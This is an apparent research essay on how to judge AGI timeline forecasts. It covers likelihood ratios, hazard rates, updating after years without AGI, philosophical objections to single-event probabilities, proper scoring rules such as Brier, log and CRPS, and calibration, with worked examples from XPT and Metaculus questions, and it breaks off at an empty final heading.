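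| Probability given to AGI in the window | How far an empty window favours Anna's 1% over it | How far an arrival favours it over Anna's 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.99 (slightly against Anna) | 0.1 (10 to 1 for Anna) |
| 10% | 1.1 | 10 |
| 50% | 2.0 | 50 |
| 90% | 9.9 | 90 |
| 95% | 19.8 | 95 |

If 2027 ended without such AI, the outcome would favour a forecaster who had given it a 1% chance over Lifland and colleagues by between 1.5 and 2.8 to 1, depending on which probability in their range one uses. That would be some evidence against their forecast, but far from a refutation.

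### Hazard rates

Forecasts for consecutive windows are easier to compare using a hazard rate, which is the probability that an event happens in the next period, given that it hasn't happened yet. With a constant hazard of 10% a year, the probability that AGI still hasn't arrived is 90% after one year, 81% after two, 5.2% after 28 and 4.7% after 29. A test that rejects the forecast if AGI takes too long to arrive would therefore need 29 years without AGI to reject a 10% hazard at the 5% level.

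| Constant hazard per year | First year by which AGI is at least as likely as not | Empty years needed to reject it |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 5 |
| 20% | 4 | 14 |
| 10% | 7 | 29 |
| 5% | 14 | 59 |
| 1% | 69 | 299 |

Rejecting a forecast always takes several times longer than the wait the forecaster considers typical. Someone who gives AGI a 10% chance each year thinks it will probably arrive within seven years, but can keep that estimate through 28 years without AGI before breaching the 5% limit. That seems too generous, and most people would surely have stopped listening by then. They would be right to if other forecasters had given lower numbers, because after 14 years without AGI the evidence already favours an annual chance of 1% over one of 10% by nearly 4 to 1.

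Low hazards are much easier to reject if AGI arrives early. If the tester had instead chosen "AGI within five years" as the rejection region, an arrival in that time would reject a hazard of 1% a year, which gives it a probability of only 4.9%. Rejecting the same hazard as too high would take three centuries without AGI.

Forecasters seldom assume a constant hazard. If we count to the end of each year, Scott Alexander's 25% by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045 imply a hazard of about 17% a year until the end of 2027 and about 6% a year after that. A falling hazard would make sense for someone who thinks that present methods will either produce AGI soon or stall. Someone who expects steady progress towards a distant goal should have a hazard that starts low and rises. Ten years without AGI would greatly surprise someone who thinks success is near, but might be just what someone who expects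 steady progress predicted.

### What an empty window does to the remaining years

A window that passes without AGI should also change a forecaster's probabilities for later dates. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 and a 50% chance by the end of 2030. In 100 equally likely futures, AGI arrives by the end of 2027 in 10, between 2028 and 2030 in 40, and later or never in 50. If 2027 ends without AGI, the first 10 futures are ruled out. AGI arrives by the end of 2030 in 40 of the remaining 90, so the probability for that date falls from 50% to 40/90, or about 44%.

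This fall from 50% to 44% follows from what the forecaster had already said and doesn't require any new theory about AI. The empty window by itself lowers the probability, so anyone who still says 50% at the start of 2028 should be able to name other evidence that has made AGI look closer. Such evidence may well exist, and a forecaster who has seen a lot of rapid progress during 2027 might reasonably go above 50%.

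At the same time, the chance of AGI between 2028 and 2030 has risen from 40% to 44%, because the forecaster no longer assigns any probability to 2027. The forecaster could therefore correctly say that AGI by 2030 has become less likely and that AGI between 2028 and 2030 has become more likely, even though this would sound like moving the goalposts.

Alexander's forecast would change more. He gave AGI a 25% chance of arriving by the end of 2027. If it hasn't arrived by then, his chance of AGI by 2034 would fall from 50% to 33%, and his median would move from 2034 to about 2040, even if he learned nothing else. His old forecast already implied this change, so the new date wouldn't be an admission that the old one was wrong.

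### Renewing the same forecast

A forecaster might give AGI a 10% chance of arriving in the next two years, and keep repeating that forecast every two years indefinitely. Many people would suspect a trick, sometimes correctly.

The repetition is consistent if the forecaster believes in a constant hazard, which here is slightly over 5% a year. A radioactive atom that has lasted a thousand years, for example, is as likely to decay tomorrow as one of the same kind that formed this morning. But a forecaster who believes this about AGI is also committed to a probability of 41% within ten years and 65% within twenty. If the forecaster states these figures at the beginning, others can hold the forecaster to them later. Repeating the modest two-year figure while declining to give the ten-year one is evasive, because no single two-year window without AGI makes the forecast look bad.

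It is also hard to see why anyone would be so sure of the hazard. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that current methods can produce AGI, with a hazard of 20% per two-year window if they can and zero if they can't. The forecast for the first window is then 10%. But each empty window is evidence that the methods don't work, so the forecast for the next window should fall to 8.9% after one empty window, 4.9% after five and 1.9% after ten. A forecaster with these beliefs who still says 10% after twenty years has either found fresh evidence in favour of AGI every time or stopped paying attention to the evidence against it. We can tell which by asking what the fresh evidence was.

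The same suspicion arises about people who say flatly that AGI will arrive "soon". Popper pointed out that a claim that something will happen eventually can't be refuted, because it may always happen later, whereas a claim with a time limit can be. In Genin's example, we can refute the claim that bread will stop nourishing us next week, but not the claim that it will do so some day. A prediction of AGI within two years can likewise be refuted. But if someone repeats that prediction after every miss and insists that the misses have no bearing on it, the series as a whole amounts to the irrefutable claim that AGI will arrive some day.

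No single outcome can clearly refute a probability forecast, but we can test a series of forecasts together. The statistician Philip Dawid (2004), in *Probability, Causality and the Empirical World*, describes a gambler who bets against a forecaster at the forecaster's own odds and may never risk more than he has. If the gambler can get richer without limit, the forecaster's probabilities are discredited. Against the forecaster who keeps saying 10%, the gambler could stake everything on "no AGI" in each window. A dollar becomes $1.11 after one window without AGI and about $21 after 29. The gambler loses it all if AGI arrives, but if 10% had been right every time, he would have had less than a 5% chance of getting that far.

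Pointing out that each empty window was 90% likely would not help the forecaster, because the gambler's winnings depend on the whole series. But the series here would take 58 years, and Dawid concedes that a definitive test of this kind typically needs infinitely many observations.

### Whether a single event has a probability

The calculations so far treat Anna's 1% as a claim that the outcome can make more or less credible. Some philosophers deny that it is a claim about the world. For frequentists, a probability is the frequency of a result in a long series of similar cases. Dawid gives the example of Richard von Mises, who accepted that a coin has a probability of landing heads but would have denied that any particular toss has one.

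Popper took a similar view in the 1930s. He thought that when we say the next throw of a die has a one in six chance of giving a five, we are describing throws of that kind. The answer therefore depends on which kind we choose. A man's chance of dying this year may be quite different depending on whether we group him with people of his age or people in his occupation, and Popper saw no general rule for choosing. AGI belongs to even more classes, including new technologies, long-standing research goals, and developments that experts have already predicted too early, and each would suggest a different probability.

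Popper accepted that people may use a probability for a single event to express how little they know about it, but insisted that the statement about frequencies is fundamental, because it alone can be tested. He later came to think that physical situations, even a single toss, have propensities, or tendencies to produce one result rather than another. Dawid replies that nobody can conceive of an instrument for measuring the propensity of a single toss. Gillies kept propensities but attached them to conditions that people can repeat. Suárez, in *A Critique of Empiricist Propensity Theories*, explains that this makes them testable, and that Gillies treats the chances of single events as subjective. So Gillies wouldn't have applied his falsifying rule to Anna's forecast as a statement about the world. She can still agree in advance to withdraw it if AGI arrives, but that is a promise about how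 she will respond.

This doubt also has a mathematical version. Suppose a coin is fair on every toss in one theory, and a second theory is identical except that the seventeenth toss has a 30% chance of heads. Dawid shows that, on his criterion, no series of results, even an infinite one, could refute one theory without refuting the other. The probability for one toss is too small a part of a theory to be tested separately. Anna's forecast is also a probability for a single event, but nobody has supplied a larger theory that it belongs to.

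Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* applies the Popperian objection to "P(doom)", the probability that AI will wipe out humanity. The essay contrasts such numbers with the work of John Graunt, who calculated from London's parish death records in 1662 that about 36 of every 100 children died before age six. Anybody could check his figure against the next year's records. But no outcome would show that a P(doom) of 30% was wrong. The essay also claims that no outcome could settle a disagreement between someone who says 95% and someone who says 50%.

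Cosmos Institute is right about the 30%, for the reason Popper gave, but its claim about disagreements is too strong for AGI. If one person gives AGI a 95% chance by the end of 2030 and another gives it 50%, the absence of AGI by then favours the lower forecast by 0.50/0.05, or 10 to 1. Human extinction is an unusual case because nobody would be left to compare the forecasts if it happened. AGI forecasts can have a closing date, and people on both sides may still be alive to compare them. Cosmos Institute itself credits the researchers who bet early that AI would keep improving with scale, because the improvements would either come on schedule or not.

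Subjective Bayesians accept that the number describes somebody's degree of belief, but they don't think this makes it empty, because anyone who states a probability is committed to certain bets. If Ben really gives AGI a 10% chance by the end of 2030, he should be willing to buy a ticket that pays a dollar if it arrives by then for 8 cents, and to sell the same ticket for 12 cents. If he refuses both, we have some reason to doubt that he believes his number. (Bets on AGI are an imperfect test, since Ben may expect a dollar to be worth much less to him if AGI arrives.) He is also committed to changing his mind in particular ways. Someone who gives AGI a 10% chance by the end of 2027 and a 50% chance by the end of 2030 has to lower the 2030 figure to 44% if 2027 ends without AGI and there is no other relevant evidence, and we can check whether they do.

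Howson (2000), in *Hume's Problem*, defends the idea behind this reply. He regards the laws of probability as rules of consistency, like the laws of logic, and argues that we can use them to reason soundly from evidence once we have some starting assumptions. He admits that they don't justify those assumptions. Anna and Ben can both bet and update exactly as they should for the rest of their lives, and they will never learn from the rules alone who had the better starting point, though they might learn it from the outcomes if they wait long enough.

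So the Bayesian reply meets only part of the objection. It shows that a forecaster can fail a test, but that test checks the forecaster's honesty and consistency. Dawid, who is sympathetic to the Bayesian view, says that this "purely psychological falsifiability clearly misses the main point", since people state probabilities to describe something outside their own heads. To check Ben's 10% against the world, we have to compare it with someone else's probability once the outcome is known, or judge it together with his forecasts on other questions.

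Before the outcome is known, the Popperians can fairly demand that Ben explain why he says 10% rather than 1%. The essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* makes this demand of extinction forecasts, and argues that calling a probability subjective merely excuses the forecaster from explaining it. Its example of a well-founded probability for an unprecedented event is a catastrophic asteroid impact. Astronomers have never observed one, but they have observed thousands of small impacts and can model how the frequency of impacts falls as their energy rises. A sceptic can check both the counts and the model. Neither Ben nor Anna has a comparably good theory of how AI progresses.

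## Scoring a low probability and a forecast of dates

Anna's 1% and Ben's 9% are the median forecasts that superforecasters and AI experts, respectively, gave in the XPT for the chance that Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists the question among those that will resolve in 2030.

Of the tournament's 169 participants, only about 30 superforecasters and five AI experts answered this question, according to Hadshar (2023), *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* The experts' 9% is therefore the median of five answers. The forecasters also stopped updating their answers on 31 October 2022, a month before ChatGPT was released. Nobody can score the forecasts until the question resolves, but we can already calculate the penalty each would receive under each possible outcome.

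### Two ways to penalise a forecast

If a forecaster gives "yes" a probability of *p*, the Brier score is (1 − *p*)² when the answer turns out to be yes and *p*² when it is no. The log score is the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, so it is −ln(*p*) for a yes and −ln(1 − *p*) for a no. Lower is better for both, although Metaculus reverses the sign of its log scores so that higher is better.

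| Forecast that Bostrom affirms AGI by 2030 | Brier if no | Brier if yes | Log if no | Log if yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (XPT superforecasters) | 0.0001 | 0.980 | 0.010 | 4.61 |
| 3% (XPT experts of all kinds) | 0.0009 | 0.941 | 0.030 | 3.51 |
| 9% (XPT AI experts) | 0.0081 | 0.828 | 0.094 | 2.41 |
| 50% (for comparison) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

If the answer is no, the superforecasters beat the AI experts by 0.008 on the Brier score and 0.084 on the log score. If it is yes, the experts win by 0.152 and 2.20. (The gap between two log scores is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, so it expresses the same evidence on a different scale.)

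On a single yes-or-no question, both rules always give the better score to the forecast closer to what happened. The choice of rule matters when a scorer adds up many questions, because the total depends on the size of the gap between the two forecasts' scores on each question. If the superforecasters kept saying 1% and the experts kept saying 9%, one yes would cancel out the superforecasters' lead from 19 noes under the Brier score and 26 under the log score.

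### Why honesty pays

Both rules are proper, meaning that forecasters expect the lowest penalty when they report the probability they believe. In *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) credit Brier with the first attempt, in 1950, to design a rule that a dishonest forecaster couldn't exploit. John McCarthy stated the property clearly in 1956.

The proof for the Brier score takes only a few lines. Suppose a forecaster believes the chance of a yes is *q* but reports *p*. The forecaster expects to pay (1 − *p*)² with probability *q*, and *p*² with probability 1 − *q*:

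*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = *p*² − 2*pq* + *q* = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

The forecaster can't change *q*(1 − *q*), which doesn't depend on the report. The other term, (*p* − *q*)², is zero if the report is honest and positive otherwise. An expert who believes the probability is 9% therefore expects a penalty of 0.0819 for reporting 9% and 0.0883 for reporting 1%. Serafini, Naylor and colleagues (2021), in *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules*, differentiate the expected log score and find that the best report is again *p* = *q*.

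A scoring rule can look reasonable and still lack this property. For example, the penalty could be 1 minus the probability given to what happened, so a forecast of 9% would get a penalty of 0.91 after a yes and 0.09 after a no. An expert who believes 9% and says so expects a penalty of 0.09 × 0.91 + 0.91 × 0.09, or about 0.16. Saying 0% would lower the expected penalty to 0.09. Anyone who thinks a yes is less likely than not has the same incentive, so Anna and Ben would both do best to say 0%, and they would get the same score even though they disagree.

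Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* makes the same point with a fair die. A forecaster who knows that the chance of a six is about 17% gets a better average score under this "naive" rule by forecasting 5%. The review *Forecasting* (2020) reports that the rule, known as the linear score, is still in common use.

Specialists can also adopt an improper scoring rule without noticing. Seismologists compared earthquake forecasts using a "parimutuel gambling score", which treats each forecast as a set of bets against the others. Serafini and colleagues proved that a wrong forecast could score better on average than the true probabilities, and found that the direction of the bias depended on which other forecasts were included.

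### When two proper rules disagree

Propriety guarantees that the true probability does best on average. It doesn't settle which of two wrong numbers should come second.

Suppose the true chance of Bostrom affirming AGI by 2030 is 5%. The superforecasters' 1% and the AI experts' 9% are then both wrong by four percentage points. Their expected Brier scores are equal, at 0.0491, because the expected Brier score depends only on the size of that error. Their expected log scores are 0.240 for the superforecasters and 0.210 for the experts, where lower is better. The experts do better on the log score because 1% is too low by a factor of five, while 9% is too high by a factor of less than two. *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (2011) describes this as a reward for erring on the side of caution.

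If the events happen slightly less often, the two rules rank the forecasters differently. Suppose the superforecasters say 1% and the experts say 9% on each of 100 questions, and four of the events happen. The superforecasters have the better average Brier score (0.039 against 0.041), but the experts have the better average log score (0.187 against 0.194). More questions wouldn't remove the disagreement if 4% of the events kept happening. As Waghmare and Ziegel point out, proper rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with infinite data.

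Some people see this as a defect of the Brier score. In an example from *The problem with the Brier score*, an event has a 10% chance, one forecaster says 0% and another says 25%. The 0% forecast gets the better Brier score on average, even though that forecaster has called a possible event impossible. Serafini and colleagues show that, for any event less likely than not, a forecast of 0% scores better on average than any forecast more than twice the true chance. *The problem with the Brier score* concludes that the rule can't be trusted to identify the better of two forecasts.

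That conclusion goes too far, because which forecast is better depends on how it is used. Suppose that in each of the 100 cases a government can prepare for $3 million, and that being caught unprepared costs $100 million. A government that trusts the 1% forecasts never prepares and loses $400 million over the four events. One that trusts the 9% forecasts always prepares and spends $300 million. But if preparing costs $6 million, always preparing costs $600 million, and the government would have done better to trust the superforecasters' 1% forecasts. The log score gives more weight than the Brier score to cases where preparation is very cheap relative to the possible loss. Anyone scoring AGI forecasts should therefore choose the rule before the results are in and say which decisions the forecasts are meant to inform.

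### The price of saying 0%

A forecaster who gives an event a 0% probability gets an infinite log penalty if it happens. The penalty is 4.6 for a forecast of 1%, 6.9 for 0.1% and 13.8 for one in a million, and it grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. One infinite penalty makes the forecaster's average infinite, however good their other forecasts are.

This penalty is harsh, but it fits the literal meaning of 0%. A forecaster who is certain an event won't happen should be willing to bet everything they own against it to gain one cent. Under the usual rules for updating, no amount of evidence can raise a probability of exactly zero. Most people who say "0%" mean only that something is very unlikely, and the log score gives them a good reason to say how unlikely.

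The Brier score hardly distinguishes between forecasts of 1% and 0%. If the event happens, the penalty is 0.980 for the first and 1 for the second.

Metaculus avoids infinite penalties by accepting only probabilities from 0.1% to 99.9% on yes-or-no questions. Yarrow Bouchard put the probability of AGI before the end of 2032 at well under 0.1%, and so couldn't enter that forecast there. Rounding it up to 0.1% would add almost nothing to the penalty if AGI didn't arrive by then. Lowering a forecast from 1% to 0.1% reduces the penalty by only 0.009 if AGI doesn't arrive, and increases it by 2.3 if it does.

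The drawback of the log score's sensitivity is that one surprising event can decide the ranking of a whole group of forecasters. Metaculus chose the rule anyway because one of its main aims is to forecast rare events with large consequences. The log score also seems the better choice for AGI, because much of the argument is about whether small probabilities are too small, and a rule that gives nearly the same score to 1% and 0.01% can't do much to resolve it.

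### Scoring a whole distribution of dates

A scorer can evaluate a forecast of arrival dates by applying the Brier score to its cumulative probabilities, such as the probability that AGI will have arrived by the end of 2027 or by the end of 2028.

Suppose Farid gives AGI a 15% chance of arriving in 2027, 12% in 2028, 10% in 2029, 8% in 2030 and 6% in 2031. Grace gives it 2% in each of those years. AGI then arrives in 2030.

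| By the end of | Has AGI arrived? | Farid's total | Farid's penalty | Grace's total | Grace's penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | No | 15% | 0.0225 | 2% | 0.0004 |
| 2028 | No | 27% | 0.0729 | 4% | 0.0016 |
| 2029 | No | 37% | 0.1369 | 6% | 0.0036 |
| 2030 | Yes | 45% | 0.3025 | 8% | 0.8464 |
| 2031 | Yes | 51% | 0.2401 | 10% | 0.8100 |
| Sum | | | 0.77 | | 1.66 |

Grace did better for three years because she gave AGI so little chance of arriving early, but she loses heavily once it exists. The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, does the same calculation at every moment instead of once a year. If *F*(*t*) is the probability the forecaster gave to arrival by time *t*, the score is

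CRPS = ∫ (*F*(*t*) − *H*(*t*))² d*t*

where *H*(*t*) is 0 before AGI arrives and 1 afterwards. As Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, explain, this is the Brier score added up over every possible threshold. It is also proper.

The log score also works for dates, but it depends only on the probability the forecaster gave to the date on which the event happened. Farid gave 2030 a probability of 8%, for a penalty of 2.53, and Grace gave it 2%, for a penalty of 3.91. Suppose Hugo expected AGI to come from one of two projects, one due in 2029 and the other in 2031, so he gave each of those years 45% and gave 2030 1%. His log penalty is 4.61, the highest of the three. But his yearly Brier penalties add up to 0.50, the lowest of the three, because his running totals were never far wrong for long.

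Hugo's forecast was very good for most planning purposes, since few plans would fail because AGI came a year early or late. The CRPS gives credit for such near misses and the log score doesn't. But like the Brier score, the CRPS is lenient towards forecasters who give tiny probabilities to things that happen.

The CRPS also doesn't work over an unlimited period for forecasters who think AGI may never arrive. If someone gives "never" 10%, their cumulative probability of arrival can't rise above 90%. Once AGI exists, they incur a penalty of 0.1², or 0.01, every year, so the total grows without limit. The scorer has to stop counting at some date, preferably one announced in advance. Metaculus, which uses the log score for dates, has a similar rule. If an event happens after the last date in a question's range, Metaculus scores the forecast as an answer to the yes-or-no question of whether the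 event would happen after that date.

### Scoring before AGI arrives

Both date scores seem to require an arrival date, which may be decades away. Medical researchers have a similar problem. When a five-year trial ends, some patients are still alive, and the researchers know only that those patients survived more than five years. Such observations are "right-censored" in survival analysis, the statistics of how long something takes to happen.

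Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues (2026), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data*, suggest blurring the forecast in the same way as the data. If the scorer checks on a certain date and the event hasn't happened, everything the forecast said about later dates merges into a single outcome, "not yet". The log penalty is then

−ln(1 − *F*(*c*))

where *c* is the date of the check. A paper with a similar title, *Proper Scoring Rules for Survival Analysis* (2023), proves that an extension of the log score to such data is strictly proper.

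If AGI hasn't arrived by the end of 2031, Farid, who gave "not yet" 49%, gets a logarithmic penalty of 0.71. Grace, who gave it 90%, gets 0.11. The CRPS also has a censored version, which adds up the squares of the cumulative probabilities up to the date of the check. Using the yearly figures, it gives Farid 0.695 and Grace 0.022.

The check doesn't measure what the forecasters expected after 2031. If Farid had put his remaining 49% on 2032, he would get the same score as someone who had the same numbers up to 2031 but put the remaining 49% on the next century.

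Scoring forecasts of AI milestones only on the events that have already happened would be a serious mistake, because it would favour people who expect everything early. At any given time, the milestones that AI has reached include more than their share of those that came early, and people who expected delays would get no credit for the milestones still outstanding. The scoring date also mustn't depend on how close the event seems. If a sceptic could have the forecasts scored whenever AGI looked imminent, "not yet" would be judged correct more often than it should.

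Statisticians have also made subtler mistakes. Jonkers and colleagues cite a proof that an earlier version of the CRPS for censored data need not be proper. In their simulations, scores that use the forecast itself to help fill in censored outcomes sometimes ranked a worse forecast above the true probabilities.

Metaculus's forecasts for weakly general AI, its easier milestone, are an example. In December 2024 the median for Anthony's question was 30 May 2027. It had moved to 11 December 2026 by 28 January 2025, and to 14 October 2026 by 2 March. As of 5 December 2026, the October date has passed and the December date is six days away. The question was still open when Metaculus listed it in the autumn, with a new median of 3 September 2027.

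Suppose no system has qualified as weakly general AI by 11 December. The January 2025 forecast gave this outcome a 50% chance, so its penalty is −ln(0.5), or 0.69. A sceptic who had given it a 90% chance would have a penalty of 0.11. The result favours the sceptic by only 1.8 to 1. Any forecast has a penalty of 0.69 if its median date passes without the event, and the forecasters gave that a 50% chance.

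Metaculus publishes the dates by which its forecasters give a 25%, 50% and 75% chance of arrival. Drawing straight lines between those dates gives rough scores for other forecasts on the same day:

| Date of forecast | Median | Chance of arrival by 11 December 2026 | Log penalty if it hasn't arrived |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 30 May 2027 | 43% | 0.56 |
| 28 January 2025 | 11 December 2026 | 50% | 0.69 |
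| 2 March 2025 | 14 October 2026 | 52% | 0.72 |
| 18 July 2025 | 2 May 2027 | 43% | 0.56 |
| 20 June 2026 | 23 June 2028 | 26% | 0.30 |

The June 2026 forecast gets the best score, but it had an unfair advantage. It covered less than six months, and the forecasters already knew that no system had qualified in the previous year and a half. A fair comparison would use forecasts made on the same day. The penalties may also depend less on AI's abilities than on whether anyone ran the Montezuma's Revenge test.

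We can prepare a similar check for the XPT, which also had a question on when "advanced AI" would arrive, with a stricter list of tests that still included Montezuma's Revenge. According to Hadshar, the superforecasters' median was 2060, with a 5% chance of arrival before 2035. The median of the nine AI experts who answered was 2046, with a 5% chance before 2029. If nothing has qualified by 2035, the superforecasters' penalty will be 0.05 and the experts' will be about 0.23, on the same straight-line assumption.

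The XPT also avoided waiting for long-run questions to resolve by using "reciprocal scoring", which rewards forecasters for predicting what other forecasters will say. This gives them a reason to think carefully now, but forecasters who share a mistaken view can all score well.

Questions with a deadline also need careful scoring. Metaculus gives the example of whether a new person will land on the Moon before 2030, which could resolve yes at any time but no only at the end. If Metaculus averaged each forecaster's scores only over the days until the answer was known, forecasters could gain by starting near 100% and coming down later. They would get full credit for their high forecasts if a landing came early, and if nobody landed, years of lower forecasts would reduce the penalty in their average.

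Metaculus prevents this by averaging scores over the whole period for which the question was due to stay open, and counting the remaining time as zero if the question resolves early. Anthony's question on weakly general AI opened in January 2020 and closes in 2200. If a system qualifies in September 2027, more than 95% of that period will count as zero, and even the best forecaster's score will be tiny.

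### How much luck is in one score

The proof that the Brier score is proper also helps to separate bad luck from bad judgement. The expected penalty was (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*), and if *q* is the true chance, only the first part comes from the forecaster's error. Someone who correctly gives a fair coin 50% always gets a penalty of 0.25. Someone who says 1% about an event with a true chance of 2% has an expected penalty of only about 0.02, because the question was easier. A scorer should therefore compare people on the same questions, as the XPT did.

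Even then, the score from one question is mostly noise. Suppose the AI experts' 9% is exactly the right probability for the Bostrom question. The superforecasters' Brier score would then be worse than the experts' by 0.0064 on average. But it would be better by 0.008 if the answer is no and worse by 0.152 if the answer is yes, so the outcome affects the gap far more than the average difference in skill does.

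Metaculus warns that scores on individual questions aren't very informative. Serafini and colleagues recommend calculating a range of plausible values for the average difference between two forecasters' scores, and declaring no winner if the range includes zero. A single question doesn't provide enough data to calculate that range.

People find it hard to withhold judgement after a dramatic event. Lerch and colleagues describe how the press celebrated economists who had predicted the financial crisis of 2008, and begin their paper with an epigram that John Owen published in 1607. In it, everyone calls Ancus wise because the bad advice he followed turned out well, and calls Cato a fool because his careful preparations turned out badly.

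If Bostrom affirms AGI in 2029, the expert who said 9% will beat the typical superforecaster by a wide margin. That expert's score would be 0.828 whether they understood the technology better than the others or just happened to pick a higher number.

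## Calibration: how many forecasts it takes, and whether it carries over to AGI

A single score is mostly luck, so anyone deciding whether to trust Anna's 1% will want to see her record on other questions. If events she gave a 1% chance have happened about 1% of the time, her forecast seems worth taking seriously. But the record has to be long enough to separate skill from luck, and skill on other questions has to carry over to AGI. Another difficulty is that a forecaster who knows nothing can be well calibrated.

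### Building a calibration table

To check calibration, a scorer groups forecasts by their stated probability and counts how many of the events in each group happened. Suppose Ines has answered 200 questions, always with one of three numbers:

| Ines's forecast | Questions | Events that happened | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 12 | 12% |
| 50% | 40 | 18 | 45% |
| 80% | 60 | 42 | 70% |
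| All | 200 | 72 | 36% |

Her 10% forecasts were about right, but her 80% forecasts were overconfident. Most people use many more than three probabilities, so scorers usually group forecasts into ranges. This can hide large differences at the bottom of the scale, where a range of 0–5% groups a forecast of 4% with one of 0.01%.

Ines's average Brier score is 0.169. Statisticians split this score into three parts:

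Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability measures how far the stated probabilities were from the frequencies. The scorer squares the gap in each row (2, 5 and 10 percentage points) and averages the squares over all 200 questions, which gives 0.0037. Lower is better, despite the name. Resolution measures how far the frequencies in the rows differ from the overall frequency of 36%, again squared and averaged. Ines gets 0.0651. Higher resolution is better, because it means she could tell likely events from unlikely ones. Uncertainty depends only on the questions and equals the overall frequency times its complement, or 0.36 × 0.64 = 0.2304. Reliability minus resolution plus uncertainty is 0.0037 − 0.0651 + 0.2304 = 0.169.

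Suppose Jonas answers all 200 questions with the base rate, or overall frequency, of 36%. He is perfectly calibrated, so his reliability term is zero, which is better than Ines's. But his resolution is also zero, so his Brier score is 0.2304, much worse than hers.

Ines's mistake is also easier to correct. Anyone who has seen her record can read her "80%" as 70%, but no such adjustment would make Jonas's forecasts informative. In *Calibeating* (2023), Foster and Hart show how to turn any forecaster's numbers into new forecasts that remove the calibration error without losing the ability to tell events apart. They conclude that people looking for expertise should test forecasters by their Brier score, not their calibration.

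*Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion* (Jain and Perchet, 2026) shows why with an imaginary town where the weather has an 80% chance of staying the same from one day to the next. Over ten days, an honest forecaster who knows this gives an 80% chance of rain after a wet day and 20% after a dry one. A vague forecaster says 60% or 40%, and an extreme one says 100% or 0%.

| Forecaster | Frequency of rain after the higher forecast | Frequency of rain after the lower forecast | Passes the calibration test? | Brier score |
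|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest (80% or 20%) | 80% | 20% | Yes | 0.16 |
| Vague (60% or 40%) | 60% | 40% | Yes | 0.24 |
| Extreme (100% or 0%) | 80% | 20% | No | 0.20 |

The extreme forecaster fails the calibration test but gets a better Brier score than the vague forecaster, who passes. (The log score would give the extreme forecaster an infinite penalty.) Jain and Perchet study experts who know the truth and have a reason to be vague about it, such as a financial platform whose users spend less time on it when its forecasts are precise. A calibration test prevents such an expert from being wrong on average, but the expert can still withhold information.

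### How many forecasts it takes

It takes many forecasts to test whether low probabilities are accurate. Suppose Anna has made 300 independent forecasts of 1%. About 3 of the events should happen if she is right, and about 9 if the true rate is 3%, but chance can make these cases hard to tell apart. Suppose a scorer decides beforehand to reject her forecasts if seven or more events happen. The scorer then has about a 3% chance of rejecting them if they are right, and about a 20% chance of accepting them if the true rate is 3%. With only 100 forecasts, an equally strict test would fail to detect a true rate of 3% about 65% of the time.

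If none of the 300 events happens, the scorer can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%, because a rate of 1% would produce such a run only 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). As a rule of thumb, the upper bound is three divided by the number of forecasts. A bound of 0.1% therefore requires about 3,000 forecasts with no events, or more than eight years at one forecast a day. Bouchard, whose probability for AGI was lower still, would need a longer record.

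It takes far fewer questions to find out whether Anna or Ben is closer to the truth. If she says 1% and he says 9% on the same 50 independent questions, she expects at most one event and he expects four or five. The chance of three or more events is about 1% if Anna is right and about 84% if Ben is right. So a fairly small record could show that 1% is much too low for some class of questions, even though it couldn't distinguish 1% from 0.1%.

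The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that forecasters' track records can't be used to identify people who overestimate rare events. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, they calculate that it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the first forecaster has the better log score, and about a trillion with the Brier score.

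Those figures are so large partly because the two forecasters answer different questions, so one may get easier ones. If they answered the same questions, about 100,000 would be enough under either rule. Only about 1,000 of those would concern events with a true probability below 1%, and the forecasters' scores would be identical on the rest. Most people will never answer anywhere near 1,000 independent questions about very unlikely events, but an organiser could collect that many. An ordinary record wouldn't reveal the error, as Narayanan and Kapoor say, but they are wrong to call it undetectable.

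### When many questions count as a few

All these numbers hold only if the questions are independent. Questions about AI often aren't, because progress on one benchmark tends to come with progress on others.

Suppose Ben gives each of 30 AI benchmarks a 10% chance of being beaten by a new model next year. He thinks there is a 20% chance of a fast year, in which each benchmark has a 40% chance of being beaten, and otherwise each has a 2.5% chance. Together these give his 10% (0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 2.5% = 10%). But in a fast year about 12 of the 30 will be beaten, and in a slow year probably one or none. His calibration table will make him look miscalibrated either way, even though he has made no mistake.

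To estimate how much evidence such a record provides, statisticians divide the number of questions, *n*, by 1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*, where *ρ* is the correlation between any two outcomes. In this example the correlation is 0.25, so Ben's 30 benchmarks count as 3.6 independent questions, and even 3,000 would count as slightly less than four. A correlation of only 0.05 would still reduce 300 questions to the equivalent of about 19. A sceptic who gave each of 300 benchmarks a 1% chance of being beaten, and saw none beaten, would not have shown that the rate is below 1%, because the rate could be several times higher and progress that year could have been unusually slow.

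Asking about more years is therefore more useful than asking about more benchmarks. Feedback also matters. According to Kadane and Lichtenstein's *A Subjectivist View of Calibration* (1982), consistent forecasters should always expect to be well calibrated if they learn each outcome before making the next forecast. Without that feedback, on a set of questions that look alike to them, they should expect it only if they regard the events as independent. Ben's benchmarks don't meet this condition, and neither do many long-range questions about AI that people answer at one sitting. The XPT's forecasters, for instance, stopped updating their forecasts a month before ChatGPT came out, so its release could affect the accuracy of many of their answers at once.

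### Passing the test without knowing anything

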